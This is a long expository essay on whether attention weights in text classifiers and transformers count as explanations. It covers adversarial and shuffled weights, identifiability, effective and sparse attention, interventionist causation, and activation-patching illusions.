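In BERT, a transformer encoder, $d_v$ is 64. For a text of 128 tokens, each row of attention weights can therefore vary in at least 63 dimensions without changing the head's output, and for one of 512 tokens, in at least 447. Every later layer receives the same vector, so the model's output does not change either. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and conclude that the weights are not identifiable for long texts. They add that the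 room for change can be very small when a row puts nearly all its weight on one token, because most changes would soon make some other weight negative.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention to separate the part of the weights that affects a head's output from the part that does not. The second part is the weights' projection onto the null space, which is the set of all changes to the weights that add nothing to the output. Subtracting this projection leaves effective attention, which gives the same output as the original weights.

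In BERT, the two kinds of attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and grew less alike as texts got longer. Earlier work had found that heads in the middle layers put a lot of weight on the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. That peak disappeared in effective attention, which supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when attending to other tokens would not be useful.

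*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tested the idea on five language-understanding tasks. Attention patterns with vertical stripes, which mostly come from attention to marker tokens, became less common on all five, and on one task their share fell from 28% to 12%. Weight shifted from separators and punctuation to nouns, verbs and pronouns. But the classification token at the start of the text kept its weight, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested from a single example.

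Effective attention is harder to read than ordinary weights because its entries can be negative or greater than 1. In the first example above, it is about $(0.42,-0.21,0.10)$, which does not sum to 1. Every set of weights on the line segment has this same effective attention, which is proportional to the token logits. In general, effective attention depends only on the value vectors and the head's output. It can be used to find which positions are relevant to the output, but not to recover the weights that the attention module computed.

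Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, objected that weights that do not form a probability distribution are hard to interpret. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only changes that also keep the sum of the weights at 1. The resulting weights can be negative, although the paper claims to prove that they never are. With token logits $(4,-2,1)$ and weights $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, the projection gives about $(0.82,-0.15,0.33)$.

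Naim and Asher also offer a harmless interpretation of why attention weights in text classification can change without changing the prediction. If several passages of a review would each be enough to make it favorable, high attention to any one of them should give the same answer. That would account for alternative weights that shift attention from one telling phrase to another, but not for those that shift it to an uninformative word such as "was".

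### Making attention sparse

Another remedy is to have the model attend to only a few positions. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but other functions do. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained LSTM and transformer classifiers with such functions on IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups.

Sparse attention narrowed down which hidden states mattered, but not which words. A gradient-based measure of how many words influenced each hidden state ran from 0, for influence from a single word, to 1, for equal influence from all. For the BiLSTM, the average on IMDb was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparse attention, and on SST it was 0.93 and 0.91. A model that attends to three positions can therefore still use information from the entire text. As attention became sparser, its correlation with the importance of the input words fell.

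One doubtful claim by Meister and colleagues is that the importance of the input words became more evenly spread as sparsity increased. The correlations they report are negative (−0.935 for the BiLSTM on IMDb), which by their definitions would mean that importance became more concentrated. The evidence from the hidden states does not depend on this claim.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) reports a more favorable result for tasks where the correct output depends on only a small segment of the input. Training methods that encourage sparsity improved interpretability on these tasks, although some models were accurate without attending to the right segment. The two results are compatible because sentiment in a long review is rarely confined to one segment.

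### Which weights could the model have computed?

These geometric conditions for an unchanged output involve the token logits or value vectors, but not the parameters that compute the attention weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) made this objection to the proof by Brunner and colleagues in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. In a transformer, the query-key computation has to produce all rows of the attention pattern together. If queries and keys have 64 entries, the table of scores has rank at most 64, so every row is a combination of at most 64 independent rows. Many attention patterns that satisfy the proof's conditions would need a table of higher rank.

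For IMDb reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative attention patterns per review that left the head's output unchanged. Every pattern required a score table of rank above 64, which the head cannot produce. But they constructed the patterns at random, and random tables almost always have full rank. The test therefore shows that the head cannot produce typical alternatives, but rarer ones that it can produce may still exist.

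A model's outputs for many inputs can reveal more about how it computes attention than its output for one. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, for a single layer of attention heads, the outputs for all possible inputs determine the matrices that set the attention weights, if heads with identical matrices count as one. This holds even if each output is a single number.

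However, more inputs do not always help. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar null space for steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. If a direction has no effect on the model's output for any prompt, testing more prompts cannot show how much of that direction a steering vector should contain.

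Suppose two positions in one of the 2019 text classifiers have the same hidden state. Detached weights can divide the positions' combined weight in any proportion without changing the prediction. The attention module, however, must give them equal weights, whatever its parameters, because it computes both scores from the same vector. If the hidden states differ but have the same token logit, the division still doesn't affect the prediction, but the module may give one position more weight, depending on what it learned in training.

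## What is lost when the weights are separated from the parameters that compute them?

A trained attention module limits which weights can occur together, and Jain and Wallace's replacement experiments ignored those limits. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that this undermines the experiments as evidence about explanation. They make the case in one short paragraph of their paper. Training adjusted the module's parameters together with those of the other layers, so the parts depend on one another, and replacing the module's output by hand degrades the model. It also removes the reason for thinking that attention explains anything, which is that the model was "trained to attend to the tokens it chose". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

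1. Attention weights have a claim to explain a prediction only because the model learned, in training, to attend as it does.
2. No trained module computed the weights that Jain and Wallace substituted.
3. The substituted weights therefore have no claim to explain the model's prediction.
4. Substituted weights count against the original ones only if they are an equally good explanation of the same prediction.
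5. The experiment therefore doesn't count against the original weights.

The fourth step comes from Jain and Wallace themselves, who called the alternative weights "equally plausible" as explanations. The argument only defends the original weights against refutation and gives no evidence for them as explanations.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because "only because the model learned to attend as it does" can mean several things. It may mean that the weights must be ones that some trained module could produce, that the later layers work properly only with the weights they received in training, or that weights are explanatory because they are learned. Wiegreffe and Pinter's paragraph has traces of all three readings, and some hold up much better than others when tested.

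### Could any module produce the substituted weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace never showed that any model could compute the adversarial weights. Perhaps no single setting of the parameters would produce those weights for every text.

For the averaging encoder this is easy to prove. Since that encoder ignores context, a word gets the same score in every review when there is no query. By the softmax formula,

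$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{was}}}{\alpha_{\text{waste}}}=\exp(s_{\text{was}}-s_{\text{waste}}),$$

and this ratio is the same in every review that contains both words. A search that treats each review separately may favor "was" in one review and "waste" in the next. No parameters of this classifier could do both.

The proof fails for a BiLSTM, whose hidden state for "was" changes with the surrounding text. The constraint is therefore weakest for the encoder the dispute is mostly about. The remaining difference is how freely the search can choose weights. The IMDb test set has 4,356 reviews with an average of 179 tokens, so a separate search for each review can set about 775,000 weights independently. A module has to produce all of them with one set of parameters.

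A large enough module can produce almost any weights for a single text. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) proves this for transformers. If a head's queries and keys have at least as many entries as the text has tokens, and the token vectors are linearly independent, the head's matrices can be chosen to produce any table of positive weights. Smaller heads cannot produce every table, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used this limit against the proof by Brunner and colleagues. But the limit matters less for sparse tables, in which each position attends to only a few others. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a proof that the number of dimensions needed to approximate such tables grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Adversarial weights can be very sparse. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's example of an IMDb review, Jain and Wallace's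 search put all the weight on one token.

Whether a model "could" produce some weights also depends on which parameters may change. If only the attention module may change, the hidden states stay the same, so the new weights at least apply to the same vectors. If the encoder may change too, far more sets of weights become possible, but the resulting heatmap belongs to a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter later trained whole models to attend elsewhere, with partial success. This version of their objection therefore identifies a gap in the 2019 evidence that later experiments can fill, and it no longer applies where a trained model does produce the divergent weights.

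### Do the later layers need the module's own weights?

In *The Logic Traps in Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretations*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case that the parts of a network depend on each other. They argue that a network works as a whole, so giving one part weights from elsewhere makes the rest "meaningless". On this view, the network Jain and Wallace tried to interpret was no longer a trained model.

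Shuffling the attention weights does not always make a network's final layer meaningless. Tutek and Šnajder's AG News classifier sorted news almost as well with shuffled weights as before. Performance fell much more on some other datasets, so how much a model depends on its weights varies with the task. Transformers also tolerate some replacement. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention patterns of several pretrained transformers with constant ones, averaged over many inputs, and found a mean relative drop in performance of 8% across six tasks. This replacement is mild because the constants are averages of weights that the model itself computed. Better models also lost more than weaker ones, which suggests that they rely more on weights computed for each input.

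How much an unnatural internal value matters depends on what the later layers do with it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) consider a change harmless for many claims if the later layers ignore it. They consider it pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the model can then give the expected answer by a route it would not normally take. They add that the harm always depends on the claim being tested.

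In the 2019 classifiers, an unnatural average can activate very little, because only one linear layer and $\sigma$ follow the averaging. Whatever attention weights someone substitutes, the input to $\sigma$ is a weighted average of the token logits, so it stays within their range. Language models have no such guarantee. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) changed hidden states, not attention weights, and checked whether the resulting answers relied on activity outside the later units' normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions relied on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject–verb agreement task when the search for interventions had to avoid the directions that normally carry the relevant information.

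The classifiers do have a subtler dependence, which shows up in the gradients. Let $S=\sum_t\alpha_t z_t$ be the weighted sum of token logits and $y$ the correct label, 0 or 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the training signal that reaches a hidden state through the average is

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\right|_{\alpha\ \text{fixed}}=\alpha_t\,(\hat y-y)\,\theta .$$

A position with a weight near zero gets almost no training signal by this route. If the module consistently gives "was" such a weight, training does little to adjust the token logit there directly, and the logit's value is largely a by-product of training the encoder for other positions. The adversarial search relies on such values when it moves the weight to "was".

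This gives Wiegreffe and Pinter a good reason to deny that the model really based its prediction on "was". It is weaker support for "waste" as the explanation, because the final layer would have returned the same 0.01 without the emphasis on "waste", even if the token logit at "was" is an accident of training.

### Does training itself make the weights explanatory?

The remaining version of the first step concerns origin. On this version, learned weights can explain and hand-set weights cannot, even if the numbers are identical. That sounds mysterious, but the arithmetic of training gives it some content. The effect of a small change in one attention score on the weighted sum is

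$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_t}=\alpha_t\,(z_t-S).$$

For a positive review, training raises the scores of positions whose token logits are above the current sum and lowers the others. For a negative review, it does the opposite. The module thus learns to favor hidden states that help produce the right label, which is a reason to expect the learned weights to be informative.

The same formula shows that the appeal to training is weakest when the hidden states are alike. These are also the cases in which a search can replace the weights most freely, so they give Jain and Wallace's result its strongest support. The two examples used earlier to explain why weights can be interchangeable both have weights $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. With token logits $(4,-2,1)$, the expression for the first token is $0.6\times(4-2.2)=1.08$. With the nearly equal logits $(2.3,2.2,2.1)$, it is $0.6\times(2.3-2.24)=0.036$,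 thirty times smaller. Training therefore has little influence on how the module divides its attention among similar hidden states, although some influence could survive from an earlier stage of training, when the hidden states may have differed more.

Training can also teach the module something other than importance. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained sentiment classifiers on IMDb reviews with an odd restriction. The module could take the whole review into account in choosing its weights, but it could attend only to the first five tokens and to four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were added to every review. The extra tokens carry no information about any particular review, so a module that picked out important words would ignore them. With the simpler of two designs, the weights on the training data came out like this:

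| Reviews | "A" | "B" | "C" | "D" | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |

The module computed the sentiment itself and encoded it in the attention weights, with attention to "A" meaning positive and attention to the others meaning negative. The later layers had learned to decode these weights. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut. Their experiment shows that such codes can arise, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary classifiers, because the restriction left the module few useful words to attend to.

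These weights meet every condition in Wiegreffe and Pinter's paragraph. A trained module computed them, and the later layers were trained along with it. Yet someone reading a heatmap of the weights would conclude that the letter "A" made the review positive. Bai and colleagues blame joint training. The later layers learn only from the combinations of text and weights that the module selects, much as a study of uranium miners includes only people who were strong enough to become miners. One of their remedies is to train the later layers on random weights, then freeze those layers and train the attention module. Bai and colleagues thus see the mutual dependence that Wiegreffe and Pinter want an adversary to respect as a cause of misleading heatmaps.

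Wiegreffe and Pinter do not treat attention weights as an explanation just because the model learned them. They trained a version of each classifier with all attention weights fixed to be equal, and on AG News it scored an F1 of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. They then dropped that dataset from the rest of their study, although its attention weights had been learned like any others, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jacovi and Goldberg generalize the point, noting that researchers had regarded attention as "inherently interpretable" and insisting that any such label is only a claim until someone has tested it.

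### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that existence does not entail exclusivity, an argument that does not depend on where the weights came from. Researchers offer a heatmap as one possible explanation of a prediction, and it can still be an explanation even if other weights would lead to the same prediction. The final layer could have reached the same number in many ways, but the trained module produced one particular set of weights.

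With the nearly equal token logits $(2.3,2.2,2.1)$ and weights $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$, the first token contributes $0.6\times2.3=1.38$ of the total of 2.24, or 62%. It is therefore correct to say that the sum in this run came mostly from the first token. But moving all the attention to the second token would have changed the predicted probability by only 0.004, so the emphasis on the first token made almost no difference. The heatmap is an acceptable account of what went into the result, at least when the token logits are this similar, but it does not show what the result depended on.

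Whether the argument about exclusivity holds therefore depends on the kind of explanation sought. If the aim is a plausible rationale, a second rationale does no harm, and Wiegreffe and Pinter add that only a study with human readers could evaluate either one. If the aim is a faithful explanation, they concede that when a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, its attention does not show how it gets from input to output. They accept exclusivity as a fair requirement in this case and insist only that the rival weights come from a model, so their objection rests entirely on the argument about primitives.

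Jain and Wallace acknowledged that their search might be uncovering alternative explanations that are also plausible, in which case the original weights would be a sufficient reason for the prediction but not an exhaustive one. They thought a model should then highlight all of its plausible explanations, though they allowed that others might accept just one. A heatmap of attention weights does not highlight them all. Because the weights sum to 1, emphasizing one of two sufficient phrases takes emphasis away from the other, and the reader cannot tell a sufficient phrase with low weight from an irrelevant one.

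Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to two assumptions about what faithfulness requires. The prediction assumption, which they connect with Jain and Wallace's experiment, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. The model assumption, which they connect mainly with Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.

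Applied strictly, the prediction assumption favors Wiegreffe and Pinter. The explanation method being tested is to show the weights that the module computes, which gives exactly one heatmap for any one text. The adversarial heatmap is not an output of that method, so the method has not explained one decision in two ways. But the model assumption is doubtful for their purposes as well. Two classifiers can agree on every review and still work differently inside, and a faithful method should then give different heatmaps.

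### What hand-set weights can still test

Jain and Wallace have a good answer to the claim that hand-set weights prove nothing. The final layer's prediction depends only on the vector it receives, so if a trained module and a search procedure produce the same weights for the same hidden states, the prediction is the same. The claim that a model classified a review as negative because most of its attention was on "waste" is about how that emphasis affected the final layer's output. Anyone can test it by changing the weights, however the new ones are produced.

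The answer is that the fourth step of the argument is wrong, because substituted weights can matter without being a rival explanation. Putting the attention on "was" can show that the emphasis on "waste" made no difference, even if no one thinks "was" is why the review is negative. Jain and Wallace invited the objection by calling the two heatmaps equally plausible. Elsewhere they describe their aim more modestly, as finding out how far a particular heatmap "uniquely induces an output", and that aim does not require the substituted weights to explain anything. Whether replacing the weights in this way is a fair causal test is a separate question, and the fact that the new weights are artificial does not settle it.

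If someone uses the heatmap only to report which hidden states the module gave the most weight, the experiment cannot test that report, because it remains true whatever the final layer would have done with other weights. Most readers take much more from a heatmap, namely that the highlighted word is the reason for the prediction.

Rejecting every substituted heatmap would not show that the original one is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this. In their article for general readers, they write that "we really can't say with certainty" what attention weights reveal about models in general, and they urge researchers to test each task and model separately. In the 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that researchers have to convince others that the properties they test for are meaningful.

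### Is attention the right tool for finding important words?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that much of this dispute is unnecessary. In their reading of the literature, attention heatmaps are usually meant to show which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input saliency methods are designed for that purpose. They score each word by following gradients back from the output, passing relevance back layer by layer, or removing words and observing the change. Bastings and Filippova therefore see no remaining argument for using attention for that goal and that reader.

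Their main reason is that saliency methods typically cover the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe a single point along the way, after the encoder has mixed the words. The gradient makes the difference exact. In a classifier without a query,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_t}=\alpha_t\,\theta+\alpha_t\,(z_t-S)\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial h_t}.$$

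The gradient of the prediction with respect to a hidden state has two terms. The first is the hidden state's effect as content, with the weights held fixed. The second is its effect through the attention module, which would compute different weights if the hidden state changed. Detaching the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, deletes the second term. An ordinary gradient keeps both terms and continues back through the encoder to the words. It therefore preserves the link between weights and module that Wiegreffe and Pinter defend, without treating the weights as an explanation.

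Attention takes slightly less computation than gradients because it needs only the forward pass that produces the prediction. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one more line of code and one backward pass. They also find it odd that researchers check attention against gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use them as the explanation. They cite a study in which saliency methods aligned words better than attention did, even in machine translation, where researchers first plotted attention weights.

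Their case is weaker on what should replace attention. They endorse no particular saliency method and acknowledge that some give unreliable results, so a developer who gives up attention for saliency still has to decide which method to trust. Removing words has much the same problem as setting weights by hand, because the shortened text may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. In their 2022 survey of the debate, Bibal and colleagues report a comparison of attention with five other explanation methods that found only slight agreement among any of them.

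Bibal and colleagues also reply directly to Bastings and Filippova. They first argue that models learn attention to improve performance anyway, so it would be convenient if it could serve as an explanation without extra tools. This is a reason to hope that attention is faithful, but gives no evidence for it. They also argue that the debate has led to methods that bring attention closer to being an explanation. This argument is better supported, since training methods such as Tutek and Šnajder's do tie the weights more closely to individual words.

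Recent tests on language models do not consistently favor saliency over attention. *ICE* (2026) evaluated attention and gradients on seven models, from GPT-2 to 8-billion-parameter Llama. It recommends attention for judging the sentiment of short texts and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, either method for long texts, and gradients for topic classification with Mistral 7B. The results also depend on the test. For one Llama model on one inference dataset, attention's win rate was 86% when the test deleted words and 43% under the other procedure. These findings count against Bastings and Filippova's claim that attention has nothing to offer a developer, but not against their demand that researchers state what an explanation is for and who will use it. Bastings and Filippova also consider finding out what attention heads do inside a transformer a good research goal.

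### The dilemma about heatmaps

If attention weights are a primitive, a weight of 0.74 on "dull" is just a number that the final layer receives, and other numbers are equally legitimate inputs. Jain and Wallace's experiment is then a fair test, and the explanation fails that test for many texts.

If the weights are not a primitive, because they get their explanatory force from their link to training, the experiment is a much weaker objection. But the explanation must then include that link, so it consists of the weights, the module that computed them, and the text it computed them from. A heatmap shows only the weights. In "a dull film", it shows that "dull" received about 4.5 times the weight of "film", so its score was higher by 1.5. It doesn't show what the module detected in the hidden state at "dull", or whether it would detect the same thing in another review. Defenders of attention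 who take this position have argued that a heatmap alone is incomplete.

Wiegreffe and Pinter made their argument in a blog post before their paper appeared, and Jain replied by asking why researchers show heatmaps for a handful of examples. The same question applies to the position they take in the paper. They require a serious adversary to be a complete model that behaves consistently over a whole dataset, and it is hard to see why a serious explanation should need only a heatmap of one sentence.

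The best defense of heatmaps is that training gives us a reason to trust them, even though it isn't part of them. A patient can learn something from a thermometer reading that leaves out how the thermometer works, but nothing from a number someone wrote on the display with a pen, even if it happens to be correct. On this view, hand-set weights are like the number in pen. The comparison preserves the intuition behind Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument and lets people keep using heatmaps.

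People trust a thermometer because someone has checked its readings against known temperatures. Training optimizes an attention module for correct predictions, not for accurate heatmaps, and Bai and colleagues' classifiers show that a model can predict correctly while its heatmap is misleading. For the BiLSTM classifiers, the closest thing to such a check is Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, which found weak agreement.

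## Is overriding the weights a fair causal test?

Jain and Wallace put detached weights into a classifier and observed the effect on its output. Philosophers of science have a theory of what experimenters can establish by setting one quantity to a chosen value and observing the effect on another. Grimsley and colleagues used this theory to argue that nobody can run a proper causal experiment on attention weights.

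### What makes an experiment causal

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation identifies what an outcome depends on, so anyone who has it can answer what he calls a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". Heavy rain explains a flood because the river would have stayed lower with less rain. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm.

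Air pressure normally moves a barometer's needle. The experiment depends on overriding that connection by pushing the needle by hand. Someone who instead waited for the pressure to move the needle would see a storm follow, but could not tell whether the pressure or the needle had caused it.

An intervention also has to be surgical, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. A drug trial fails this condition if the patients who get the drug also get better nursing. Grimsley and colleagues give an example in which A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. To measure A's direct effect on C, an experimenter has to change A while holding B fixed.

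### The argument that attention resists intervention

Grimsley and colleagues accept that Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, who set weights to zero, were attempting interventions of Woodward's kind, but they deny that the interventions were surgical. A surgical intervention holds all the other relevant variables fixed. Attention weights depend on everything the earlier layers compute, and in their view these experiments held only some of the relevant variables fixed. They add that changing selected weights does not change the output smoothly, especially when the output is a choice between classes.

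They conclude that surgical intervention on attention is impossible, so attention weights cannot provide causal explanations, whatever a particular experiment finds. They therefore agree with Jain and Wallace's slogan but reject the evidence for it. They extend the conclusion to deep networks in general and recommend looking for non-causal explanations. One of their examples is the mathematical explanation of why nobody can cross every bridge of Königsberg exactly once.

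The argument does not fit the classifier, which has the same structure as their three-variable diagram. The hidden states $h$ affect the weights $\alpha$, and both affect the prediction $\hat y$ directly, since the model averages the hidden states using the weights. Testing what the weights do therefore requires changing $\alpha$ while holding $h$ fixed. Jain and Wallace did this and also left the final layer unchanged. Few sciences allow such control, but a post by the Stanford AI Lab points out that deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems and that researchers know every causal connection between their components.

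The override removes only the connection from $h$ to $\alpha$, and every intervention removes the connections into the variable it sets. The post uses the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which $M_{\alpha\leftarrow\alpha'}$ is $M$ with $\alpha$ held constant at $\alpha'$.

Overriding attention weights cuts their connection to the parameters that normally compute them, but that doesn't by itself disqualify the experiment. Randomized drug trials cut a similar connection. Doctors normally decide who gets a drug by looking at the patient, while a trial assigns it by chance, so the treatment no longer depends on the patient's condition. We can still learn about the drug from the trial.

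Grimsley and colleagues also present a larger diagram, in which one variable affects another only through several intermediate ones. They say this system resists surgical intervention because holding the intermediate variables fixed would block the effect, but an experimenter has no reason to hold them fixed. Flipping a light switch is a fair way to test whether it controls a lamp, even though the switch works through a current in the wire. The objection about smoothness is also weak, because in these classifiers the probability is a smooth function of the weights, and only the label jumps when the probability crosses 0.5. The account doesn't require smooth effects anyway, since a switch counts as a cause even though it turns the lamp on abruptly.

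Their point about earlier layers does hold for a different question, which is how the words of a text lead to a prediction. The encoder is part of that process, and overriding the weights doesn't test the encoder's role.

Grimsley and colleagues say that Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same argument "implicitly", but the two objections conflict. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who deny that the weights are a primitive, object that the experiment disconnected the weights from the module that computes them. Grimsley and colleagues object that it did not isolate attention well enough. No experiment on a trained model can satisfy both, because an experimenter cannot set the weights while the module still controls them.

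The case against experiments on a single attention weight is stronger, because the weights sum to 1 and one cannot change alone. In the invented review "a dull film", the weights are 0.10, 0.74 and 0.16, and the token logits are 1, −4 and −1. If the weight of "dull" is lowered from 0.74 to 0.44 and the remaining 0.30 goes to "a", the probability of a positive review rises from 0.05 to 0.18. If the 0.30 goes to "film" instead, the probability rises only to 0.11. The effect of putting less attention on "dull" therefore has no single value, since it depends on which tokens receive the removed weight.

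An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by specifying every weight, as Jain and Wallace did, or by changing a score before the softmax, since scores can vary independently. Lowering the score of "dull" until its weight is 0.44 keeps the other two weights in their original proportion and gives a probability of 0.13.

### What an override can answer

Overriding the attention weights shows whether they affect the prediction for given hidden states. It can't show whether a different text would have led the model to attend elsewhere, because the experimenter has bypassed the module that computes the weights.

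Each question about attention needs its own experiment:

| Question | What the experimenter has to do |
|---|---|
| Given these hidden states, would other weights change the prediction? | Set the weights and keep the hidden states |
| Would the model attend elsewhere if the text were different? | Change the text and record the new weights |
| How much does a word affect the prediction, by any route? | Change the word and record the new prediction |
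| Could a model attend elsewhere on every text and still predict as well? | Train another model |

Readers of a heatmap usually want to answer the third question, whether a particular word influenced the prediction. Overriding the weights gives only indirect evidence about this. If changing the weights does not change the prediction, the word cannot have influenced it by attracting attention, but it may still have done so through the content of the hidden states.

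Jain and Wallace's adversarial search also answers the first question less directly than their shuffling experiment does, because a prediction can depend on the weights even if some other weights would leave it unchanged. In the earlier example with token logits $(4,-2,1)$, infinitely many sets of weights give a probability of 0.90, but putting all the attention on the second token gives 0.12.

On Woodward's account, a causal explanation shows how the outcome would vary over a range of changes. Shuffling samples changes without regard to their effect, whereas the search selects changes that leave the prediction the same. For the review that calls a film "a waste of time", half of the random shuffles moved the prediction by no more than 0.006. This is therefore better causal evidence than the more striking heatmap that highlights "was" instead of "waste", which shows only that one particular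 change made no difference.

### States the model never enters

Overriding the attention weights is a genuine intervention, but it may show little about how they affect the model's predictions in normal use. The final layer was trained on the averages that the attention module produced, and an override may give it an average unlike any of them. Similarly, a drug trial at a hundred times the usual dose would show little about the drug's effects at the prescribed dose.

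Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, worked out this objection for tests that remove words from the input. Such tests treat a word as important if the model's confidence falls without it. The shortened text is often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Earlier critics had said that either the missing information or the strangeness of the text could therefore have caused the fall.

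Hase and colleagues reject that version of the objection. For a given trained model, they argue, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on things the data never corrected, such as the parameters' random initial values. In their hypothetical example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and someone tests a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token that never occurred in the training data. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for that token, which is largely arbitrary.

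They addressed this by including such inputs in training, adding a copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random and the original label kept. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on text with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. The importance scores changed a great deal. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a random search had selected as most important lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models but by only 32 in the specially trained ones. Because the two figures come from different models, the gap doesn't isolate the distortion, but it suggests that unfamiliar inputs can make an explanation look much better than it is.

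According to Hase and colleagues, one of the least disruptive ways to remove a word was to leave it in the text and stop every position from attending to it. With one of the two models they tested, accuracy was up to 4.7 points higher with this method than with the word cut out. The method overrides attention, much like Serrano and Smith's erasures, but in every layer of a transformer. Overriding attention is therefore not always more unnatural than the alternatives.

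In the 2019 classifiers, the problem is most likely to arise for tokens such as "was", because training may barely adjust their token logits. Training the classifier several times from different random starting values, and repeating the same override each time, would show how much the result depends on those values. To remedy misleading weights, Bai and colleagues train the later layers on random attention weights, which would also expose those layers to overrides during training.

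### When a patch gives the right answer for the wrong reason

The objection is more serious for language models, where many layers follow the intervention. Most causal experiments on them use activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of one component, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

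Researchers often patch only part of a value, along one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the projections of the two runs' internal states onto it, the patched state for run B is

$$\text{state}_B+(p_A-p_B)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can work by switching on a pathway the model never uses. Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $(x,0,x)$, and outputs the third value plus twice the second, so it copies its input. The first hidden value varies but doesn't affect the output, while the second would affect the output if it varied but is always 0.

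Suppose the network is running on 1, with hidden values $(1,0,1)$. A researcher patches in the values from a run on 5, $(5,0,5)$, along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which weights the first and second values equally. The difference between the projections is $4/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $(2,2,0)$ and the hidden values become $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\times2+1=5$, as it would be if the chosen direction carried the input. But in normal operation the direction contributes nothing to the output. The patch used the variation in the first value to make the second nonzero, which no input to the network would do.

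Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions and regard them as facts about the network. They also show that Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion gives a wrong result in the same example. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next layer and checks whether the patch still works. For the third hidden value, which carries the signal, the output drops from 5 to 1.8, so the test classifies the correct explanation as an illusion.

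Wu and colleagues are right about that test and about the patched network outputting 5. But the disagreement about the word "illusion" doesn't resolve the original worry. The patch shows what the network would do in the state $(3,2,1)$. Since the network is never in that state, the patch doesn't show how it copies numbers.

It is less clear how often this happens in real models. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 that seemed to encode the order of two names, in a layer that earlier work considered unimportant for the task. Wu and colleagues reply that patches in such layers produced the expected answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the problems. They see this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much patching changed the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

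### How common are unnatural states?

Grant and colleagues prove that partial patching will eventually produce unnatural states in nearly any model. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both lie on its edge. A patch that combines the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle. The same problem occurs with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also tested real models and found that three common intervention methods produced states measurably different from natural ones.

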